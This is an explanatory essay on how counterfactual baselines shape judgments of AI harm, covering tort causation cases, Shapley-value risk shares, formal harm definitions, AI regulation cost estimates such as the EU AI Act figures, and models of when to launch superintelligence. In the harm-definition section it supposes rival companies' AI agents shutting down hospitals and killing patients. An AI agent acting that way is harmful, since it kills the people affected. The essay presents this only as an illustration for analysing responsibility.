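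Courts normally ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's conduct. They have long made exceptions when this test would let every wrongdoer escape liability. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a Wisconsin case from 1927, a fire started by a locomotive merged with another fire, probably started by people, and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railway liable for the whole loss, but said the railway would have escaped liability if the other fire had started naturally.

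English judges drew a similar line for injuries. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), a driver had injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot the same leg, which surgeons had to amputate. The driver still had to pay for the lasting effects of the original injury. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1982), a worker with an injured back later developed an unrelated spinal disease that would have disabled him anyway. His employer had to pay only for the time before the disease disabled him. The judges in *Jobling* doubted some of the reasoning in *Baker*, so the line is not firm.

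These cases suggest that "it would have happened anyway" is a better excuse if lightning or disease would have caused the damage than if another wrongdoer would have. A rival AI company is much more like a second careless railway than like lightning.

Sometimes nobody can tell which defendant caused an injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women, some of whose daughters later developed cancer. The daughters often couldn't find out which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

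All these rulings are about who should pay after the damage has happened, not whether a careful company should enter a market that careless ones already serve.

### Sharing out the risk among three companies

Market share is a crude way to divide responsibility. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, proposed a more precise one in 1953. Imagine the companies joining one at a time, and record how much the total changes as each one joins. Then repeat this for every possible order:

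a company's Shapley value = average, over all orders, of (risk just after it joins − risk just before it joins)

The values always add up to the total, so none of the risk goes missing. Companies with identical effects get identical values.

Suppose Ash and Birch are careless and a third company, Cedar, is careful and shares its safety methods. With no companies, the chance of catastrophe is zero. It is 30% with Ash or Birch alone, 40% with both, and 15% with Cedar alone. It is 24% with Cedar and one careless company, and 34% with all three.

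| Order of joining | Ash adds | Birch adds | Cedar adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Birch, Cedar | 30 | 10 | −6 |
| Ash, Cedar, Birch | 30 | 10 | −6 |
| Birch, Ash, Cedar | 10 | 30 | −6 |
| Birch, Cedar, Ash | 10 | 30 | −6 |
| Cedar, Ash, Birch | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| Cedar, Birch, Ash | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16.5 | 16.5 | 1 |

Cedar can correctly say that the risk would be six points higher without it, as long as Ash and Birch carry on as they are. Amodei makes the same kind of claim about Anthropic. But Cedar's Shapley value is one point of added risk, because it averages Cedar's effect over every possible order of entry, including those in which Cedar came first and created a danger where there had been none.

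If Cedar is deciding today whether to shut down, the six points are the right figure and the Shapley value would be misleading. It has the same defect as the equal shares in Parfit's mine, because each of the five possible rescuers would get credit for 20 lives and you would still conclude that you should stay. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing the cost of a disaster or of an insurance fund, where the shares have to add up to the whole.

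The calculation also requires the risk for every combination of companies. Three companies have eight combinations, counting the one with no companies, and ten have 1,024. Historians can observe only the combinations that occurred. The result also depends on who counts as a participant. Adding chip makers and investors would change the companies' shares even if no company had acted differently.

### Two definitions of harm for AI systems

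An AI system that is supposed to avoid harm needs a definition precise enough to calculate. Two groups of researchers published one in 2022, and they put the default in different places. For Richens, Beard and Thompson it is an action. Their measure of harm is

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)), given what actually happened

U(actual) is the value of the actual outcome, and U(default) is the value of the outcome the default action would have produced on that occasion. The max prevents a benefit to one person from cancelling out a harm to another. A designer can then have the system maximise expected value minus λ times the expected harm, where a larger λ makes it more cautious.

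In the preemption example, suppose the default action is that Ash keeps its agent switched off. Birch's agent then shuts down the hospitals an hour later. If we ignore the hour, the two outcomes are equally bad and the harm is zero. The analyst can instead assume that Birch's agent still does what it actually did, which was to leave the hospitals alone. The default outcome is then 100 living patients, and Ash is responsible for the full loss. The amount of harm attributed to Ash depends on whether the analyst counts the rival's reaction, as in the case of the thief who got to Bob's money before Eve did.

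Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a level of well-being as the default, which they call the default utility d. A harmful action must cause an outcome below d. Their account of causation lets the analyst change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were, such as the fact that Birch's agent never touched the hospitals. With that fact fixed, the patients would have lived if Ash's agent had stayed off, so Ash caused their deaths. If d is set at the level of care that patients normally receive, Ash has harmed them.

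That method doesn't help when both agents attack at once, because Birch's attack is then one of the actual facts. Neither company's action alone meets the definition of a cause, but the two together do, which agrees with Parfit.

| Definition | Default | Birch would have struck later | Both strike at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual account | None | Ash does almost no harm | Neither company does harm |
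| Richens and colleagues | An action, such as staying switched off | No harm if Birch's reaction counts, full harm if not | No harm by either alone |
| Beckers and colleagues | A level of well-being, such as normal care | Ash does harm | The companies do harm together |

The definition of Beckers and colleagues gives the more sensible answer when a company's rival would have caused the same damage. It doesn't excuse Ash just because Birch was equally careless. Ash's lawyers would have to argue for a lower d. They could say that hospitals full of badly secured computers were bound to fail, so patients should have expected less. If d were low enough, nobody would count as having harmed anyone. But this argument treats d as a forecast, when patients are surely entitled to hospitals that no company's agent shuts down, however many companies have agents that might.

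## What AI regulation costs, and compared with what

Courts decide who pays after an AI system has harmed people. A government can instead require safeguards beforehand, but it usually has to estimate their cost. To do so, officials have to predict what would happen without the rule, including which laws other governments would pass and which precautions companies would take on their own.

### How US agencies build a baseline

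Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is the main US guide for federal agencies weighing the costs and benefits of important rules. Under the 2003 version, an agency should compare a rule with its best estimate of how the world would look without it. That world may differ from the present, so the agency should consider how markets will change, what other governments will require and how well companies will comply with existing rules.

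Suppose an agency wants to require a yearly $50,000 test of all AI hiring software. Today 1,000 companies sell such software and 400 of them already run the test, so the rule would cost the other 600 a total of $30 million a year. In five years there may be 2,000 companies. The rule will then cost $60 million a year if 40% of them would test anyway, but only $10 million a year if 90% would, because customers have come to expect it. The Circular advises agencies to consider several baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice makes a significant difference.

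An agency also has to decide whether to count costs that come from the statute it is carrying out. Suppose Congress requires every AI developer to have a yearly audit, which costs $2 million, and an agency adds a requirement to publish the results, which costs $100,000. The agency's rule costs $100,000 compared with a world that has the statute, and $2.1 million compared with a world that doesn't. When a rule mostly repeats what a statute already requires, the 2003 Circular tells agencies to use the world before the statute as the baseline. Otherwise the cost of the audit might not appear in any agency's analysis.

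OMB revised the Circular in 2023. *Circular A-4* (Hay and Xie, 2023) compares the draft with the 2003 text, including how each treats harms that worsen over time. A rule that stops AI-assisted fraud from doubling appears to have no benefit when measured against today's level of fraud. Whittington, a peer reviewer, objected to the draft's term "analytic baseline" because it suggests an undisputed technical answer, which often doesn't exist.

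The final version of OMB's revised Circular A-4 distinguishes "without-statute" from "with-statute" baselines, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). It applied to proposed rules from March 2024. A later journal article, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, reports that OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text.

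### The €31 billion estimate

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets into a school. To support the European Commission's April 2021 proposal, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of such duties in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined a typical AI system worth €170,000, whose maker had to meet five requirements covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. They put the cost at €29,277 a year, about 17% of the system's value.

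The Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry US think tank, used these figures to produce the much-quoted total in the title of Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The report also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS, the research institute that had led the original study, replied that September. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) calls the figure grossly exaggerated, because the main duties would apply only to high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10% of all AI systems, and because companies would do some of the required work anyway.

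Both sides' totals come from the same multiplication:

cost = AI investment × share of systems covered × 17.2% × share of the work that companies wouldn't otherwise do

Adding up the study's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025, and including the 35% coverage that Mueller later suggested, gives the following totals.

| Share of AI systems covered | No work done anyway | With the study's allowance for work done anyway | Same allowance, lower investment forecast |
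|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |

The Center's figure is in the top left corner, and CEPS's assumptions lead to the €2.4 billion in the bottom row. The largest total is 30 times the smallest, although all use the same cost per system. The last column differs only in the default trajectory of EU investment in AI, which reaches €32 billion in 2025 instead of €66 billion.

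Coverage makes the biggest difference, but the disagreement there is about what the law requires, not about the baseline. Mueller told Tech Monitor that up to 35% of the European economy was in sectors the Act treated as high-risk, and that the 10% figure was arbitrary. CEPS answered that the Act lists particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or determine who gets a place, but not every program a school might buy. The Center later shifted its argument to the Act's definition of AI. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) argues that this definition is broad enough to cover much ordinary software.

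CEPS is right that €31 billion was the cost of a different law, one that applied every duty to every AI system. But Renda and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew the true share of high-risk systems. The €2.4 billion also leaves out the cost of proving compliance to an outside examiner, which the study estimates separately. Including it brings the five-year total to €4.4 billion. Haataja and Bryson call the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist", but they also criticised the Commission's analysis.

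### What companies would have done anyway

The allowance for work that companies would do anyway is mostly guesswork. Renda and colleagues ranked industries by how heavily they used data, because they expected data-intensive companies to be better prepared. They assumed that the information technology industry, which ranked highest, would avoid half the cost. On the same scale, transport companies would avoid less than 6%. Across all industries, the reduction was about 9% in 2020.

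The researchers then let the reduction grow to 36% by 2025, partly because companies would become familiar with their new obligations. That experience may well lower costs, but companies would gain it only because of the law, so this part of the reduction doesn't belong in a baseline without the law. If the reduction had stayed at 9%, the total for all systems would be about €28.5 billion instead of €24.2 billion, and the total at 10% coverage about €2.9 billion instead of €2.4 billion.

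The Commission told Tech Monitor that companies have to make their systems robust and accurate anyway, or nobody will buy them. The robustness and accuracy requirement accounts for €10,733 of the €29,277. Mueller replied that if companies would do the work anyway, the law was unnecessary. The Commission answered that it couldn't leave people's safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will.

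Mueller's reply is only partly right. A government that subtracts voluntary work from a law's costs does have to subtract it from the benefits too. Suppose a law requires 100 companies to run a safety test, each test costs €20,000 and prevents €50,000 of harm, and 70 of the companies would run it without the law. The government should then count only the costs and benefits of the other 30 tests.

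| Companies assumed to test anyway, when counting costs | When counting benefits | Cost | Benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | €2 million | €5 million | €3 million gain |
| 70 | 70 | €0.6 million | €1.5 million | €0.9 million gain |
| 70 | 0 | €0.6 million | €5 million | €4.4 million gain |
| 0 | 70 | €2 million | €1.5 million | €0.5 million loss |

The second row is correct. A supporter who mixes the baselines can make the law look almost five times as good as it is, and an opponent can make its gain look like a loss. Mueller's reply would be decisive only if all 100 companies would have run the test without the law. The 30 that wouldn't have may be the most careless, in which case the law does more good than the second row shows.

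### One small company, two starting points

The two sides also disagreed about the cost to small companies. The Center estimated that compliance for one high-risk product would cost a business with €10 million in turnover up to €400,000, or about 40% of its profits. Most of that money would go on a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that an outside auditor checks. Commission staff, quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), said it would be "misleading" to count this cost because most companies making AI already had such a system.

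The study's highest estimate, about €400,000, was for a company with 100 employees and no such system. For a company with 50 employees, Renda and colleagues estimated first-year costs of €216,000 to €319,000 without an existing system and €159,000 to €202,000 with one. The second range includes €62,400 for oversight that they elsewhere describe as indistinguishable from normal practice. Subtracting that amount still leaves roughly €97,000 to €140,000. The Center therefore exaggerated the cost for a typical small company, but the Commission was also wrong to tell Tech Monitor that companies with existing systems would pay nothing extra.

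### Products that never reach the market

Compliance costs leave out the value of products that companies delay or abandon. Renda and colleagues did not quantify the cost of waiting for certification, and the Center's €31 billion estimate also excludes lost productivity growth and the effect of entrepreneurs leaving.

Some companies told the researchers that they might avoid making regulated systems. This lowers the study's estimate of what the law costs, because a company that leaves the market has no compliance costs. If every company left, the estimate would be zero, even though hospitals might have lost a tool that saved lives. A full account would include both such losses and the harm prevented by abandoning the products.

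### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, before the high-risk duties had taken effect, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package called the digital omnibus. It expected the whole package, which also covered other digital laws, to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Parliament adopted the AI part in June 2026, and the Council approved it later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments are now in force.

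The main change is a delay. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the principal group of high-risk systems now has until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before, and that the duties are unchanged. Another group has until August 2028. The package also adds restrictions, including on sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

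Based on the study's figures for 2025, with 10% coverage, the high-risk duties would cost €726 million a year. A 16-month delay therefore saves about €970 million compared with keeping the original schedule. It saves nothing compared with having no AI Act, because the duties had not yet begun. The same duties count as a cost when the EU enacts them and as a saving when it postpones them, though companies have paid little except for preparation. The duties were also not in force during the five years covered by the Center's €31 billion figure.

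The enacted law is the right baseline for deciding whether to postpone a deadline, but a world without the Act is better for judging how much the EU has added to companies' costs since 2021. Politicians who use the enacted law for that second purpose can announce large savings while the total burden rises. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly gained time. That fairly describes the delay, which saves money once but doesn't change the yearly cost after 2027.

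A figure for administrative savings also leaves out any benefits of the postponed duties. In 2021 the Commission defended the Act by promising legal certainty and greater public trust. If those benefits were real, the delay postpones them too. If the duties were worth 2.5 times their cost, like the tests in the invented example, the delay would save €970 million and lose about €2.4 billion in benefits. The loss would be smaller if companies weren't yet able to comply properly, for example because technical standards were late.

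### California's rules and a national law

In 2024, California's privacy agency estimated that its draft rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. It narrowed the rules before they took effect, and its estimate fell to about $1.2 billion. The final rules therefore cost about $1.2 billion compared with no rules, but save about $2.3 billion compared with the first draft. The comparison with the draft is useful for judging the revision but not the rules themselves, because the draft was never law.

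The agency did estimate some benefits. It expected the original package to prevent about $1.5 billion of cybercrime losses in 2027, rising to about $66 billion in 2036. Cybercrime leaves financial records, so its harm is much easier to price than the harm from an unfair decision by an algorithm.

State laws like California's also affect how expensive a federal bill looks. Suppose 50 AI developers operate in several states with their own AI laws, and each state's law costs each developer $2 million a year. Congress is considering a national law that would cost each developer $6 million a year.

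| State laws in the baseline | Yearly effect if the national law replaces them | Yearly effect if it is added to them |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million cost | $300 million cost |
| Five | $200 million saving | $300 million cost |
| Ten, including five that seem likely to pass | $700 million saving | $300 million cost |

The last column assumes that complying with state law does not help a company comply with the national one. If the requirements overlapped, the national law would add less cost.

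Existing state laws clearly belong in the baseline. Under the 2003 Circular, federal agencies are to consider other governments' rules, though the Circular doesn't apply to bills in Congress. It is less clear that the five future laws belong there, because if Congress overrides the states, nobody will find out whether those laws would have passed. The states might also copy one another, so that a single compliance programme would satisfy all five laws. If complying with all five cost each developer $3 million instead of $10 million, the national law would cost an extra $150 million a year even if it replaced them.

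The Commission made the opposite choice in 2021. It expected member states to pass their own AI laws if the EU didn't act, but left those laws out of its cost baseline. Including them would have made the AI Act look less expensive.

An analyst who includes state laws in the baseline for estimating costs must also include them in the baseline for estimating safety. If a national law replaces stricter state laws, developers save money partly because they take fewer precautions, and the resulting harm counts against the national law.

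### Why avoided catastrophes drop out

That harm seldom appears in the total if it is a catastrophe that has never happened. To put a value on preventing one, an agency would need to know its probability without the rule, how much the rule would reduce that probability, and how large the loss would be. Forecasters disagree widely about the probability, partly because they assume different responses from governments and companies. Agencies can estimate compliance costs from hours and wages, so their analyses give a figure for those costs but usually only describe the catastrophe in words.

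Economists can defend this practice. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a rule costing $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by at least one in 10,000. No evidence can show whether the true reduction is one in 10,000 or one in a million, so an agency could justify almost any rule by choosing a convenient number. A written description at least makes clear that nobody has measured the benefit. Regulators also leave out many costs, and Crews (2023) complains in *OMB's Problematic Circular A-4 Rewrite* that most go unquantified.

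Critics reply that people comparing totals usually treat a missing figure as zero. They also object to discounting, which gives future benefits less weight than present costs. Public Citizen (2023) argued that high discount rates favour companies over the public, and supported a proposal to cut the rate from 3% to 1.7%. Preventing $1 billion of harm 50 years from now is worth about $230 million today at 3%, and about $430 million at 1.7%. For harm five years from now, the figures are about $860 million and $920 million. The discount rate therefore matters little for people who fear an AI catastrophe within a few years, and the missing probability is a much bigger problem for them.

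The 2003 Circular offers a partial solution, break-even analysis, in which the agency asks how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify the rule. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and ignore any value in delaying the technology itself. The national law in the table costs $300 million a year compared with no state laws, so it would break even if it cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.003 percentage points. It saves $200 million a year compared with the five state laws it replaces, but if it is weaker than those laws and raises the yearly chance by 0.002 percentage points, the added risk cancels the saving. Nobody can measure changes that small, but legislators can still debate whether the law's effect is likely to be larger.

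## Weighing the costs of delaying superintelligence

A rule that slows AI development also postpones the technology's benefits. One of the largest proposed benefits is an end to ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people who care only about those alive today should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

Bostrom's main point here is that "the baseline is not safe". About 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. Critics of AI sometimes compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a player who walks away is safe. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

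### The 97% calculation

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and half the world's population is younger than about 30. If the launch goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability p of disaster, launching raises average remaining lifespan if

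(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. The arithmetic is correct, but the break-even risk depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

Bostrom notes that p could also stand for the share of people who die. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% very long lives would then be acceptable under the formula. Bostrom replies that the calculation shows only the effect on life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis.

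### Launching later instead of never

Few people who want a delay want it to last for ever. Bostrom observes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. His second model therefore lets people choose the launch date. Until then they die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, and after a successful launch at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. The risk of disaster starts at p₀, and safety research reduces it by a constant fraction each year. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

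(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by 1,400. The rate r measures how fast the risk falls, and is about 0.105 if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

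(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

With r at 0.105, that is 18.6%. The same assumptions give very different break-even risks for launching today, depending on the alternative.

| Alternative to launching now | Highest risk at which launching now is better |
|---|---|
| Never launching | 97.1% |
| Launching in ten years | 29.5% |
| Launching at the best date | 18.6% |

If the risk is 50%, launching superintelligence now gives people an average of 700 more years of life. That is 660 years more than if nobody ever launches it, but about 210 years fewer than if they wait ten years. The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it shouldn't be used to argue against a ten-year pause.

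The best date also depends on how fast safety research progresses. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 3.9 years if it falls by 50% a year, because faster research removes most of the risk sooner. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best, since waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. Bostrom's table of dates wrongly gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. The formula gives 31.4 years, as a commenter found by recomputing it.

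### Longer lives without superintelligence

Even without superintelligence, ordinary medicine or much narrower AI might add decades to people's lives. In the table below, only the death rate before launch varies, and the assumed risk falls by 10% a year.

| Average years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk against never launching | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk | Risk at the best date |
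|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.1% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 13.1% |
| 100 | 92.9% | 8.6 years | 17.3 years | 8.0% |
| 200 | 85.7% | 15.6 years | 24.3 years | 3.9% |

The break-even risk barely changes, because even 200 years is little compared with 1,400, but the best date shifts a lot, since people who aren't about to die lose less by waiting. But if superintelligence would extend remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, and medicine achieved that first, the break-even risk would drop from 33.3% to zero.

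Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could push the best date back considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. A commenter on the LessWrong version complains that he treats the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow and that expensive treatments would take time to reach much of the world. Those are reasons to doubt a breakthrough soon, but they don't amount to an estimate of its likelihood, which the best dates depend on.

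The baseline also differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with eight years left to live should favour launching at any risk up to 54%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk is down to 13%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore tend to bring the launch date forward.

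### How many people die during a delay

The model's death rate of 2.5% a year is much higher than the present rate. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The 2.5% comes from assuming an average of 40 remaining years and the same risk of death in each year, whereas most people die towards the end of their expected span. In the model, 22% of the people now alive die during a ten-year delay, compared with about 8% at the current rate.

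This doesn't affect the 97% calculation, which uses only the average of 40 years. But the best launch date depends on how many people are dying at the time, and a death rate of 0.8% lowers the rule's threshold from 18.6% to 6.4%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait becomes about ten years instead of eight months, allowing for some rise in the death rate as today's population ages. If the risk starts at Ord's one in ten, the best wait is about four years, rather than the immediate launch that was best under the original model.

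The correction matters less when Bostrom later assumes a 3% discount rate and a better quality of life after launch. With both assumptions, the best wait starting from a 20% risk changes from zero to about two years.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Many people care less about benefits that are centuries away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 years today, and an average of 40 is worth about 18, so the break-even risk against never launching drops from 97% to 44%. The baseline for ordinary medicine also matters more with discounting. If people had 100 years left without superintelligence, the break-even risk would be 23% rather than 44%.

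Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which favours launching sooner. Finally, he assumes that people value an extra ten years less when they already expect to live for centuries, which makes them less willing to gamble. The table shows the best wait as he adds each assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
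|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | Launch now | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years lose value | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

When safety research is slow, the best launch date is very uncertain, ranging in the middle column from now to 29 years away. The dates in the right-hand column vary much less.

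Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% for five years after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If ordinary medicine had already cut the death rate to 1/1,400, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

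Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should build the system quickly and then pause briefly before launching it. Amodei similarly argues that a pause is more useful once models are advanced enough for researchers to learn something from them.

### People who don't exist yet

The calculations so far give no weight to future generations. If future generations count, the main harm from waiting is the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before superintelligence is built. The deaths of people now alive matter less by comparison, because later generations could still enjoy superintelligence.

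Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calculates the best time to deploy superintelligence. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and superintelligence would end them. Suppose also that deploying superintelligence now has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, and that this risk falls by a tenth each year. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving if it waits 29 years, until the risk is below 1%. If the other dangers were ten times as great, the best wait would be about eight years. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking, and found that people who valued only their own survival should accept a higher risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous relative to everything else, and to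 increase it if not.

Even a modest concern for future people can justify a much longer delay. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their own life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%.

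Other critics think the paper misrepresents people who are alive now. Jan Kulveit objects in the same discussion that many people alive today want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a count of life-years leaves this out. Another commenter argues that earlier generations who followed the paper's reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it's worth working out what follows from one part of ethics. The paper does consider love for relatives, and concludes that concern for grandchildren roughly cancels out concern for grandparents, but that argument doesn't cover people who care whether humanity continues at all.

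Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* makes consent the main issue. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. A better estimate of life expectancy would not answer this objection. Similarly, a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation is clearly a good idea.

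One commenter defends the opposite view. He argues that if more than 10²³ future people count equally, the billions alive today hardly matter, and he rejects any morality with that result. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley accept part of this criticism, arguing that a democratic government can't base its policy on an argument that would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. But they find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

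### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones treats the benefit of AI mainly as higher living standards. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. People choose how many years to use it before stopping for good. Consumption stays constant once they stop, so the baseline is a world with no growth.

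Jones starts by valuing a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and assumes that one more year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. The extra year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. The value of a year of life relative to consumption rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

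How quickly well-being rises with consumption depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

| γ | Best number of years to use AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
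| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The technology is the same in each of these rows. Someone who accepts a one in three chance of extinction and someone who accepts one in 50 may disagree only about how much good it does to make rich people richer. The results also depend on the annual risk of extinction. If each year of use carried a 2% risk, starting would be worthwhile only if the multiple were below five. It isn't, so nobody should start.

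Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds growth without AI to the baseline, which weakens the case for taking the risk. To see why in a simplified case, suppose people care only about living standards 40 years from now and face a single risk of extinction, and AI would make them 55 times as rich by then.

| Highest acceptable risk | No growth without AI | 2% growth without AI |
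|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40% | 32% |
| γ = 2 | 14% | 6% |

Even without AI, growth of 2% a year would more than double consumption in 40 years. If γ is 2, that growth would provide over half of the benefit that AI could bring, so the acceptable risk falls by more than half.

Jones also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI lengthens lives, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra dollars do. For example, if AI cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year and people discounted the future at 1% a year, the break-even risk would be 25%, even if AI made nobody richer. This brings Jones's results closer to Bostrom's.

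### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

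These figures assume that the spending would eliminate the risk. If it eliminated only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would justify spending about 0.5% of GDP a year. Jones's full model varies how effective the spending is, and most of his scenarios justify at least 1% of GDP a year without giving any weight to future generations.

Large spending on safety is compatible with wanting an early launch. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50%, increasing the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 50% cuts the best wait before launch from 9.4 years to 3.9 and raises average remaining lifespan from about 910 years to about 1,230. That 320-year gain is larger than the 210 years people gain by choosing the best launch date instead of launching now.

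### Disagreements about the baseline and about values

Some of these disagreements are about what will happen without an immediate launch: how many people will die, what ordinary medicine will achieve, how fast the economy will grow and how much safer a delay will make AI. Evidence could narrow all of them. But evidence about death rates can't settle how much weight to give future generations, how heavily to discount the future, whether the chance of a longer life justifies the risk or whether the public must consent first.

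People with the same values can reach opposite conclusions about a pause. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become permanent, that AI development could move to less careful countries, and that hardware progress during the pause could make AI advance more abruptly afterward. Suppose the risk of launching now is 50% and a ten-year pause would reduce it by a tenth each year. If the pause ends on time, people gain about 210 years of life on average, but if it becomes permanent, they lose 660. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if it has less than about a 24% chance of becoming permanent. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should support the pause, while someone who puts it at 30% should oppose it.
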